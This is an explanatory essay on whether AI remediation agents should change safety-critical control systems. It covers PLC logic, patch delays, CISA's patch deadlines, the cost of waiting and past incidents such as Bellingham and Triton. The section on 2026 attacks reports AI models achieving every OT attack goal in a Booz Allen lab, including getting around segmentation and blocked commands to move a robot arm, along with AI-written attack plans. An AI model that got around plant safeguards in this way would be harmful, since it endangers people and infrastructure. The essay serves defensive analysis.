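# When should an autonomous agent be allowed to change safety-critical operational systems?

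## What is an operational system, and what counts as changing it?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical processes. Power grids, water works, pipelines, refineries and factories depend on it, as do the heating and door locks of many large buildings. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives a typical component life of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for office IT. Over those years the software turns out to have faults and security holes, and someone has to deal with them in a plant that is usually running. AI systems can now do part of that work. Whether a plant's owner should let them depends on which part of the control system a fix changes and what the machinery does while the fix is being installed.

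### A tank, a pump and a controller

Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, describe the first stage of a small water treatment plant that researchers use as a testbed. Raw water flows through an inlet valve into a first tank. A pump moves it on to a second tank for chemical treatment. Sensors measure the level in both tanks and send the numbers to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or breakers in a fixed cycle. Here the cycle lasts one second. Each time round, the PLC reads its inputs, runs a short program from top to bottom and sets its outputs. In simplified form the program has four rules:

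1. If the first tank has reached its high level, close the inlet valve.
2. If the first tank has fallen to its low level, open the inlet valve.
3. If the second tank has fallen to its low level, start the pump and open the second tank's valve.
4. If the first tank is nearly empty, or too little water is flowing through the pump, or the second tank is full, stop the pump and close the second tank's valve.

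Rule 4 keeps the pump from running dry, which can damage it. Rule 4 must come after rule 3 because the controller outputs only the last value set for the pump. When the second tank needs water and the first has none, rule 3 sets the pump to "on" and rule 4 then sets it to "off".

Garcia and colleagues explain that the trigger levels in these rules sit inside the real safety thresholds, the levels at which harm begins, so that the inlet valve closes while the tank still has room. The gap has to cover how far the water rises before the PLC next reads the level and while the valve is closing. As a rough worst case, if water enters at q cubic metres per second, the tank has a floor area of A square metres, the cycle lasts ε seconds and the valve needs τ seconds to close, the trigger must sit at least q(ε + τ)/A metres below the threshold. The trigger level therefore depends on the width of the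 pipe and the speed of the valve, even if the number looks arbitrary on a screen.

Controllers also depend on one another. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), which describes the same testbed, the PLC that drives the pump gets its reading of the downstream tank from another PLC.

One level above the PLC, operators watch the process on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that displays levels and alarms and accepts commands. A supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many controllers, often across a wide area, and sends commands back to them. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, so the PLC handles the second-by-second control. If the supervisory system fails, the PLC can keep applying its four rules, but the operators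 can no longer see what it is doing. Engineers write the PLC's program on an engineering workstation and load it from there.

Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, used only to bring the process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. According to NIST, these systems are found mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. A water works would most naturally use one around hazardous treatment chemicals. Designers traditionally kept the safety system physically separate from everything else so that a failure in the ordinary control system could not disable it. Some newer designs let the safety and ordinary control systems communicate.

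### Why a restart is different here

Restarting an office computer interrupts somebody's work. Restarting a PLC interrupts the four rules, while the water keeps moving.

An engineer has already chosen what the valves and pumps do in the meantime. Rockwell Automation's *Specify the output state when the controller is in Program mode* lists three options for each output once the controller leaves its running mode: turn off, turn on, or hold the last state. Schneider Electric's *Controller States and Output Behavior* describes a similar choice between keeping current values and switching to defaults. Rockwell Automation's *Specify the output state if communication fails in Program mode* covers a further setting, which determines whether the outputs switch again if the connection also drops. None of these options is safe in every situation. If the pump holds its last state, it may keep running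 when the first tank empties, because rule 4 is not there to stop it. If the pump turns off, the second tank gets no more water, which affects every later stage.

Restarting a controller has its own hazards. In the manual for its S7-1500 controllers, Siemens (2023) explains that a start clears all memory that the engineers have not marked as retentive and resets that data to its start values. If an operator adjusted a level last month and the program keeps it in non-retentive memory, the restart brings back the old level. If the controller detects an error during startup, it returns to its stopped state, and a pause of seconds becomes an outage of unknown length. Even the complete backup that Siemens recommends before loading a changed configuration puts the controller into STOP mode.

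This is why NIST says rebooting is an acceptable response in office IT but may not be in OT, where owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

### Operating and changing

Operating a plant means acting within its existing limits, for example by starting the standby pump, opening a valve by hand or moving a set point inside its permitted range. A protective relay on a power line that disconnects faulty equipment without a command from the control centre is also operating within existing limits, because engineers fixed its settings beforehand. Changing the plant means altering the software, logic, settings, network or access that define those limits.

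Engineers can operate a system and change it from the same workstation, so the location of an action does not settle which kind it is. In the working water treatment plant behind *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025), engineers adjust process parameters from the SCADA workstation, which can count as ordinary operation, but they can also use it to change the system by loading new control code into every PLC.

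A more useful test is whether the action changes how the system will behave next week. An operator who starts the standby pump leaves the four rules unchanged, but an engineer who raises the high level in rule 1 changes how the tank behaves every time it fills, whoever is on shift. Set points are harder to classify. If the control system enforces a range, moving the value within it is operation. If the system accepts any number, operators can also change the plant from their screen, and the distinction between operating the plant and changing it exists only in a procedure manual.

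The distinction matters because a mistaken change can remove the limit that would have caught the next error, whereas an operator's unwise request leaves the limits in place to catch it.

### Six ways to fix a problem

The remedies for a fault or an intrusion reach into the control system to very different depths.

Blocking a connection, typically with a firewall rule or by disabling a port, changes only the network. It leaves the software on every device alone, which makes it an attractive first response to an intruder. But the blocked connection may carry the second tank's level to the pump's controller. Depending on how the engineers programmed it, the controller may then stop the pump or keep using the last level it received, and the pump may keep filling a tank that is already full. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) considers attackers who drop the commands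 to one pump in a similar plant, and concludes that this could upset the chemical dosing and therefore the water quality. A defender's firewall rule can drop the same commands. On a power grid the effects can spread further. NIST describes a hypothetical case in which the loss of a SCADA radio link takes a large generating unit offline, and the resulting imbalance leads to a wide blackout.

Resetting a host, meaning any computer on the network, involves no editing, but its effects depend on the host. If the host is an operator's screen, the PLCs keep running, but the operators can't see the process for a few minutes. If it is a PLC, the process is uncontrolled during the restart, and some settings may come back with different values. A controller reset therefore counts as a change. How deeply an action modifies a system is a poor guide to its danger, since a reset can stop a plant without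 rewriting any code.

Installing a patch replaces part of the software on a server, a workstation or an operator's screen. Its physical effects are mostly indirect. The patch may require a restart, conflict with the control application, or need more processor time than an old machine has available, which can delay readings. A late reading uses up the margin between trigger level and threshold, just as a slow valve does. NIST says both the vendor and the plant should test an update first. That testing and the wait for a planned outage are a large part of why operators delay patches.

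Firmware is the software built into the device itself, underneath the control program. A new version can change how the device behaves even if the control program stays the same. For example, several functions of Siemens controllers depend on particular firmware versions. An update generally takes the device out of service, and one that fails halfway can leave a controller unable to start. Some OT equipment is at remote sites, so recovery may have to wait for a technician to drive there.

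An engineer who edits the control logic means to change the plant's physical behaviour. The four rules show how small a harmful edit can be. If rules 3 and 4 are swapped, every line of the program is still present, it loads without an error, and the plant runs normally as long as the first tank has water. But when the first tank runs low while the second needs filling, rule 3 now overrides rule 4 and the pump runs dry.

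Reading the code alone may not reveal such a fault, because the code contains no description of the water. This was the reason Garcia and colleagues built HyPLC, which translates between PLC programs and models that include the physics. The statement they set out to prove has the form

A → [{ctrl; plant}*] S

A safety proof for a control system shows that if the starting conditions A hold, the safety property S still holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts (ctrl) and the physical process responds (plant). Editing the control logic replaces ctrl, so the old proof no longer applies. Most plants have no such proof and rely on testing and on engineers who know the process.

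Altering a safety limit may mean changing a single number, either a trigger level in the PLC or a threshold in the safety instrumented system. If the new limit is too tight, the plant trips (shuts down automatically) unnecessarily, but if it is too loose, the levels, flows and alarms look the same as before, perhaps for years, until the process reaches the point where the old limit would have stopped it. Of the six actions, this one leaves the least evidence in the plant's later behavior that the change was right. NIST advises owners to leave the physical key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. On models that block new programs in that position, someone has to turn the key at the cabinet before the limit can be changed.

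### Advising, preparing, executing

A remediation agent is an AI system that diagnoses a fault, weakness or intrusion and can carry out the fix itself. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes AI agents more broadly, as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own. An owner can choose how much of that ability to use by giving the agent one of three roles.

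An advising agent reports what it thinks is wrong and recommends a fix. An engineer decides whether to accept the recommendation, works out the details and makes the change. An agent that prepares a change produces what is needed to make it, such as a firewall rule, a patch package or an edited control program, and a person then applies it. An agent that executes a change holds the necessary credentials and sends the commands.

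CISA and its partners make a coarser distinction between passive AI, whose recommendations can go through the plant's existing change process, and active AI, which influences control directly or updates the control logic. They urge caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise owners to limit active control that has no human in the loop. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in operational technology at all.

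Preparation does not fit that scheme well. It counts as passive because a person presses the button, but that person is running something the agent composed. How much this protects the system depends on the person's chance of noticing, for example, that rules 3 and 4 have changed places.

AI agents are already technically able to change operational systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models moved industrial equipment within minutes in an isolated laboratory. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether to reboot a live process.

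The same model can fill any of the three roles, and its credentials determine which ones are open to it, regardless of its instructions. An agent told only to advise can still execute changes if it has an engineer's login on the engineering workstation. Because the six remedies differ so much, permission to "fix problems" is too vague to grant or refuse. An owner might reasonably let an agent block connections between the office network and the plant on its own, have it prepare patches for an engineer to install, and take only advice from it on safety limits.

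## Why do operators delay patches, and when does waiting cost more?

Most plants have people who know how to install patches, but the patches still wait for months. An AI agent can shorten the wait only where it removes a cause of the delay, and several of the causes have little to do with the work of installing patches.

### Why the fix waits

A patch that needs a restart has to wait for a planned outage. According to Claroty, a company that sells security for industrial and medical devices, such systems seldom have routine maintenance windows for security updates, so patching has to share the outage with the mechanical work the plant was stopped for. SecurityWeek covered a survey by another security vendor, TXOne Networks, in which nearly 60% of respondents patched during planned downtime and 47% named fear of disruption as an obstacle to regular patching.

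Owners may also have to wait for the control system's vendor. After a software company patches its operating system, the vendor has to check that the control application running on it still works. An owner who installs the patch before that check takes on the risk alone. In the same TXOne survey, 41% of organisations held patches back until the vendor supported them. Claroty adds that many manufacturers require their control systems to stay at particular patch levels.

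Owners could do more of the testing themselves if they had a realistic system to test on. An office can try a patch on a spare laptop, but few water works have a duplicate plant. A test bench with the same PLC and the same program will show whether the controller starts and the four rules load. But the bench has no water, and its valve may be simulated by code that closes it instantly. Insane Cyber's *OT Patching* warns that a patch which works in the laboratory may have unforeseen side effects in the field. An agent could run a thousand tests on the bench overnight, but they would all miss any effect the bench doesn't reproduce.

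Some devices have no patch to install. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, owners stay tied to a vendor's firmware for 15 to 30 years, and for a significant share of installed devices the vendor may no longer offer any support.

Installing an available patch can leave an owner worse off. Insane Cyber notes that unofficial updates may void a support agreement. *Episode 121* of the Industrial Cybersecurity Insider podcast covers manufacturers' "don't touch it" policies and the added pressure from warranties. Certification can also discourage patching. If a regulator approved one version of a device, as Claroty says of medical equipment, a new version may need approval too.

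The most common reason in the TXOne survey was a lack of people or expertise, which 48% of respondents reported. An agent could help most with this problem, by keeping the inventory, reading the advisories and preparing the tests. It can't create a planned outage for patching, write firmware updates for equipment whose vendor has closed, or renegotiate a warranty. A manufacturer that objects to the plant's own engineers changing its controller would probably object to an agent doing so too.

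### How long it waits, and how often that matters

The newest survey figures on patching are hard to reconcile. A 2025 study by the security company Kaspersky found that 31.4% of organisations patched their OT monthly, 46.9% every few months and 12.4% once or twice a year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Cyber Breaches are Reportedly Leaving Unprepared Organizations Vulnerable* (2025). In TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), 90% of 200 senior executives in Europe, Asia, the Americas and the Middle East said that they patched frequently or very frequently. TXOne Networks' *From Visibility to Action* contrasts that result with a coverage figure of only 24%. Both numbers can be right, since a company may patch a few servers every month and never patch its controllers. The executives may also be more familiar with the patching schedule than with the plant itself.

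An older survey was bleaker. In 2023 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that fewer than 30% of facilities tested vendor-approved patches and installed them on a defined schedule. The surveys asked different questions of different samples, so the differences between their results aren't evidence of a trend. Only the Kaspersky study reports how long organisations went between patches, and for about 59% of them it was a few months or longer.

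Dragos' *Launched* (2026) draws on the company's own analysis of advisories, the published warnings about industrial products, so it depends less on what managers say about themselves. In 2025, 25% of advisories came with neither a patch nor any other mitigation, and Dragos had to supply alternative mitigations for 52%. Where there is no patch to install, the owner needs a compensating measure, which is a protection used in place of a patch that cannot yet be installed. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance suggests isolating vulnerable devices on the network, allowing only approved applications to run, and monitoring closely.

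Waiting is often the right choice even when a patch exists. Dragos judged that 3% of the vulnerabilities needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance cycle or a compensating measure, and 27% were not worth fixing (the figures are rounded). It found attackers actively exploiting 4%. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) reports that researchers have confirmed real-world weapons for only 29 (1.32%) of 2,203 flaws with a high or critical score in 2024 and 2025. An agent that patched every flaw with such a score would make many changes to the plant that prevented few attacks.

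Those low rates probably understate the danger somewhat, because undetected attacks aren't counted and Dragos found adequate monitoring of the OT network in only 46% of its assessments. Attackers also move faster than most maintenance schedules. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which covers the same Dragos research, puts the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit at 24 days in 2025. A plant that patches every few months will usually still be vulnerable by then.

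### The three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to federal agencies on how fast they must fix software flaws. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may further narrow the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. As Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, sets them out, an agency has to answer four questions:

- Is the vulnerable device publicly exposed?
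- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The answers produce sixteen cases. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists them one by one, and pairing them by exposure shows how much that single answer is worth:

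| Known exploited | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with forensic check | 14 days |
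| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic check | 3 days, with forensic check |

The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker got in before the fix.

Federal civilian executive agencies must meet the directive's deadlines by 7 December 2026. The directive does not cover private utilities, and the North American grid has a separate patch rule with a 35-day deadline. Contracts may require contractors to meet the federal deadlines, and FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, has made matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026.

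It is unclear whether agencies can meet three-day patching deadlines. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who formerly ran CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CyberScoop also cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median fix took 43 days.

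Operational technology (OT) makes this harder, and federal agencies have a lot of it. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, counts more than 8,000 federal buildings, owned or leased, with heating, power, water and door systems. Only 7 of 22 agencies that a government watchdog reviewed had fully met the requirement to inventory such devices. The patching company Automox interprets CISA as treating a device as exposed unless the agency can prove that it isn't, which an agency can hardly do for a controller it has not listed. The shortest deadlines may therefore apply to the equipment that is hardest to patch in time.

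The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the directive also does not address flaws with no available patch, which is where the Dragos figures show that OT most needs guidance. Agencies that have severe difficulty with a particular patch can, however, take the case to CISA. In October an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, asked CISA for a separate OT directive. Greig's summary of the group's proposals includes inventories, network segmentation, remote access and tested backups, but no patch deadline.

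### What attackers achieved in 2026

The case for patching quickly rests on what attackers can now do to plants. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning issued in August by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, reported that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers, including models that run safety functions. The agencies assessed the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They urged owners to patch as soon as possible, to test every update before installing it, and to take controllers off the internet. An owner with no test copy of the system will struggle to patch quickly and still test every update first, but taking a controller off the internet requires neither a patch nor a vendor's approval.

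Other attackers had already caused physical harm. Greig reports that by October they had hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been online, and it had default passwords or none, and a software patch would not have added the missing ones. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes lost water pressure and flooding at utilities in at least seven states, and a British gas-turbine plant that attackers kept offline for four days.

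Pogorelec describes a laboratory test by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm. The firm built an isolated network to stand in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robot arm, and gave leading AI models eight attack objectives. The models achieved all eight. In one run, a model got from the outer perimeter into the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and in the last test a model took control of the arm and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first. Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or flagged their activity, one controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start, but the models often found another way.

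Booz Allen chose both the network and the objectives, so eight out of eight is not a success rate for real plants. The timing is harder to dismiss, because sixteen minutes is too short for any patch process, whether run by people or agents, once an attack is under way. That is a reason to be able to cut a connection quickly. Pogorelec notes that the models mostly relied on ordinary device functions and default passwords, which would remain after a patch.

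A second test measured planning alone. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best model with publicly downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2%. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan, but Sabin adds that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt one.

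Attacks with AI agents then rose sharply in the autumn. Patrick Miller, who runs an OT security consultancy, gathers the evidence in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, published on 1 December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise from September across several sectors. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving agent-based attack tools, some of them in critical infrastructure. Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about their caseloads, and most said breaches in October were 30% to 100% above the level of either October 2025 or the rest of 2026. These counts cover organisations of every kind, so they measure the threat to control systems only indirectly. Pogorelec describes one intrusion in which an attacker used commercial AI to look for a way into a water system. Investigators found no evidence that the attacker reached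 the controls.

### Does cutting exposure beat patching faster?

Miller responds to the rise by advising OT owners to limit their exposure rather than rely on patching faster, which they have never been able to do. He accepts CISA's view that the new tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the underlying weaknesses. Of the four questions in the directive, he says, exposure is the only one whose answer the owner controls. Attackers decide which flaws they exploit, and the flaw itself determines whether they can automate the attack and how much control they gain. He therefore advises owners to put their control systems behind a single managed entry point and to treat that perimeter as "the whole job", citing a count of 134,000 industrial control hosts reachable from the internet.

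CISA's deadlines mostly support his argument. In six of the eight rows of the table, taking the device off the public internet lengthens the deadline, in one case from 3 days to 60 and in two others from a fixed limit to the next major upgrade. The water attacks also fit his argument, as does the finding in SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* that the same kinds of intrusion were slower and easier to detect and manage in well-designed networks.

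The two remaining rows are a problem for him. One covers the most dangerous kind of flaw, which attackers already exploit, can automate and can use to take total control. CISA sets a three-day limit for that flaw whether or not the device is exposed, evidently because it does not trust a perimeter to stop an attack. Field evidence supports that caution. Dragos found stolen or misused credentials for remote-access gateways in 73% of the incidents it has ever handled, and poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments. Moving everything behind one entry point also shows attackers where to concentrate, and Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* adds that gateways and remote-access devices often sit close enough to production for an intruder to cross over with little resistance.

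Miller's advice still applies, but more narrowly. Once the controller is no longer exposed, the gateway becomes the device that needs urgent patching, and a gateway is usually much easier to patch. It is newer, its vendor still supports it, and restarting it interrupts remote access while the controller keeps applying its four rules. The controller can do so only if none of the readings it needs pass through the gateway, as the second tank's level might.

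### Pricing the wait

Deciding whether to patch now or wait is partly arithmetic. The figures in this example are illustrative. A controller has a flaw, a patch exists, and the next planned outage is 20 weeks away. Each week there is a 0.05% chance that somebody exploits the flaw and causes a $50 million loss. Installing the patch while the plant runs carries a 5% chance of a trip that costs $4 million. Installing it during the outage costs $10,000 in labour.

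| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now, with the plant running | 0.05 × $4m | $200,000 |
| Wait, then patch in the outage | 20 × 0.0005 × $50m + $10,000 | $510,000 |
| Isolate, wait, then patch in the outage | 20 × 0.00005 × $50m + $10,000 | $60,000 |

Waiting unprotected costs $500,000 in expected attack losses alone, so patching the running plant is the better of the first two options. The third option is to isolate the controller while waiting. Assuming isolation cuts the weekly chance of an attack to a tenth, waiting becomes better than patching the running plant.

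Write n for the weeks of waiting, λ for the weekly chance of an attack, L for the loss, C for the cost of patching in the outage, p for the chance of a trip and D for its cost. Waiting is cheaper when

nλL + C < pD

The break-even attack rate is therefore

λ* = (pD − C) / nL = ($200,000 − $10,000) / (20 × $50m) = 0.00019 a week

or about 1% a year. Above that rate the owner should patch now, and below it the owner should wait.

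Nobody knows λ for a particular flaw in a particular plant. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports that, in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, 21.5% of organisations had an incident within a year and 40.3% of those incidents caused downtime, so roughly 9% of organisations had downtime from an incident that year. That figure covers every cause and every size of loss. The example's 0.0005 a week is equivalent to 2.6% a year for one flaw and a very large loss. That is high for a typical flaw, but perhaps not for an exposed one that attackers already exploit. The autumn's rise matters most near the break-even point. If the attack rate doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002 a week, the expected cost of waiting rises from $110,000 to $210,000, and patching becomes the better choice.

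Isolation needs to cut the attack rate by a factor of only about 2.6 to make waiting cost less than patching live. However, a blocked connection may itself trip the plant. At the same $4 million per trip, waiting with a tenfold cut in the attack rate still costs less as long as the chance that isolation causes a trip stays below 3.5%.

The example also overstates the benefit of patching, because it assumes that the patch removes the whole risk. If attackers could get in just as easily with a stolen login, the patch prevents only part of the expected loss. When that part is less than 38%, waiting is cheaper even without isolation. Given how often Dragos finds compromised credentials, an owner should ask how much of the risk the patch would remove before booking an engineer or starting an agent.

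Expected cost has limits as a guide. A 1% chance of losing $50 million has the same expected cost as a $500,000 bill, but a small utility might survive the bill and not the loss. Expected cost also doesn't account well for injuries or deaths, which either an attack or a bad trip can cause. It does show what a remediation agent would have to improve. Speed alone is worth little here, since the patch is ready and the owner could install it today. An agent that patched the running plant would have to cut the chance of a trip from 5% to below 1.5% to have a lower expected cost than isolating the controller and waiting for the outage.

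## What has gone wrong when live systems were changed?

The 5% chance of a trip in that example was only an illustration. Finding the real figure for a plant would require counting every change engineers made while it was running, but investigators mostly write about the changes that ended badly. Their reports do show how a small change to one computer can affect the physical process, and why capable people did not expect it to. Three of the six cases below happened at industrial sites. The other three come from telecoms and office IT and are included as analogies for plant control.

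### Two database records on a live pipeline

On the afternoon of 10 June 1999, two controllers in Renton, Washington, were running the Olympic Pipe Line Company's 400-mile system through its SCADA computers. In the control centre's computer room, a third employee was adding two records to the system's historical database to store pump vibration readings. At about 3:28 p.m. a pipe burst in Bellingham. About 237,000 gallons of gasoline ran into a creek and caught fire an hour and a half later, and two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002), reconstructs the half hour before the rupture.

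The SCADA software let users add records while the pipeline was running. The employee, a pipeline controller on special assignment as system administrator, had no formal training in that software. At about 3:10 he saw errors in the log. He checked his records repeatedly and found nothing wrong. He concluded that the problem was elsewhere and left the control centre without telling the controllers.

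Meanwhile, one of the controllers was switching the gasoline to a different delivery point. This normally raises the pressure in the line, and controllers respond by starting a second pump at the unattended Woodinville station. At 3:18:58 the command to start that pump failed. Until then the computer had collected readings from the field about every 3 seconds. The interval grew to 30 seconds, and two minutes later to more than 400. As the pressure rose, automatic protection stopped pumps along the line and closed the inlet valve of the Bayview terminal. Upstream of the closed valve, the pressure rose from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch in about a minute, and the pipe broke.

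Like the water plant's PLC, Olympic's local equipment kept working without the supervisory system, and the valve protected the terminal. But no local device reliably protected the pipe between stations. A relief valve at Bayview was unreliable because its control was badly adjusted, so the pipe depended on a person in Renton being able to start a pump many miles away. The two new records probably left that person unable to start it.

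The NTSB listed the live database work as the fifth of five probable causes. A construction company had also damaged the pipe in 1994, and Olympic had misjudged the inspection data that showed the damage. The NTSB concluded that the controller could probably have prevented the pressure surge if the computers had kept responding. The historical database and the control functions ran on the same machine, and everyone used one shared login with enough privileges to take up all of the machine's capacity. Recording a pump's vibration could compete for that capacity with a command to start a pump.

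Olympic had a second, identical computer on standby. It copied every change in the main computer's database, including the two new records, so switching to it did not remove them. The administrator brought it into service at about the moment of the rupture, and it never worked properly. A supervisor then rolled back the change by deleting the records from the restarted main computer, and by 3:48, 20 minutes after the rupture, the readings were arriving at the normal rate.

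Restarting the line then added to the spill. Bayview's inlet valve had closed on high pressure 41 times in the previous six months, and each time the controllers had restarted the line without trouble. At 4:11 they began restarting it again. The pressure trend that would have revealed the rupture had been on the standby computer, which was off until about 4:04, and the controllers did not yet have a ready-made screen to display it. Olympic estimated that 1,890 of the 5,638 barrels lost, about a third, escaped during the restart.

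The NTSB blamed the database work because the slowdown began shortly after the records were added and ended after they were deleted. Analysts later fed deliberately faulty records into the system many times and never reproduced the failure. Deleting the original records had restored the computers but also removed the best evidence. The NTSB advised pipeline operators to try all such changes on a separate, offline system first, which Olympic has since done. The advice is sensible, but this accident supports it less than it seems to, because the analysts' tests would not have revealed a problem with the change.

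### A missing number at a nuclear plant

On 7 March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, causing a 48-hour emergency shutdown (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, *Washington Post*). The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronize data between the two systems. *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant* (Garabito) quotes the article as saying that the restart after the update reset the data on the control system, and safety systems responded to the missing data as if the cooling water had dropped.

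The plant's own notice, in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real shortage of water rather than the false alarm that version suggests. The reactor was at full power when it lost the pumped supply that replaces the water it boils off. It shut down automatically when the level in the vessel fell to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero, and the top of the fuel is at about 150 inches below. Backup systems started at 35 inches below zero and restored the level, though the flow from one of them oscillated until operators took manual control. When it filed the notice, the plant was still investigating why the supply had failed. Both accounts can be true if the missing data first caused equipment to cut off the water and the level then really dropped.

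The dependency here was a two-way data link, though an engineer could reasonably have assumed that a computer monitoring a control system only reads from it. A rule that classifies changes by the device they touch would have treated this as an office update that needed no review by the plant. The backup pumps restored the water, which undoing the update would not have done.

Control networks also commonly depend on office networks. In NIST's guide to OT security, Stouffer and colleagues describe control networks that rely on office services, such as the one that translates device names into addresses. The office network may be less reliable than the plant needs, and a technician who restarts one of its servers may not know that any controller uses it. Stouffer and colleagues also warn that ordinary traffic on a control network can use up capacity that control messages need.

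A failure at another US nuclear plant, Browns Ferry in Alabama, shows how hard such links are to see from outside. In August 2006, operators shut down its Unit 3 by hand after the controllers of two pumps stopped responding. According to the NRC notice quoted by OODA Loop, a controller in the plant's water-cleaning equipment, which was connected to the plant's computer network, failed at the same moment. Simultaneous failures in unrelated equipment suggest a shared cause, but a drawing of the pumps alone would not have shown one.

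### A safety system that nobody suspected

In the 2017 Triton case, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of an industrial plant in the Middle East and put their own code into its Schneider Electric Triconex controllers. The code had a flaw which, according to a press article circulated by InfoSec News, set off a safety response in June that shut down the plant. The staff blamed a mechanical glitch. In August several more systems tripped and the plant shut down again. This time the owner called in investigators, who found the malware.

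Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that Triconex controllers block new programs unless their key switch is in the "program" position. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a Dragos report that the key was in that position during the attack, and that the safety system was connected to the operations network against recommended practice. Somebody had presumably left the key there after legitimate work. With the key in that position, the controllers' protection depended on keeping them off the operations network, which the plant had not done.

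Cisco notes that loading a complete new program erased the altered code, so an engineer who suspected it in June could easily have removed it. But the plant's staff were looking for a mechanical fault, so the code, or at least the intruders' access, survived until August.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants with the same controllers to show operators an alarm whenever the key is in the program position, and to remove the key and lock it away. This advice conflicts with letting an agent maintain safety logic by itself, because the agent could load a program on these controllers unaided only if somebody left the key in the program position, as the intruders found it.

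### Three analogies from telecoms and IT

In a phone network, unlike a refinery, nothing overheats when a router stops, and engineers can usually restart equipment without damaging it. These failures are useful mainly because investigators, or the companies themselves, examined how the change got through review.

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, carried its mobile, home phone and internet traffic over a single core network. On 8 July 2022, during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade, its staff deleted a filter to tidy up the configuration of some routers at the edge of the core. The filter had limited which internet routes those routers passed on. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, reports that without the filter, the edge routers sent the core routers far more routing data than they could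 process. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software for Windows computers, sent its customers a file of detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls this a content configuration update, released as part of regular operations. The program that checked the file worked with 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). The file passed the check, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

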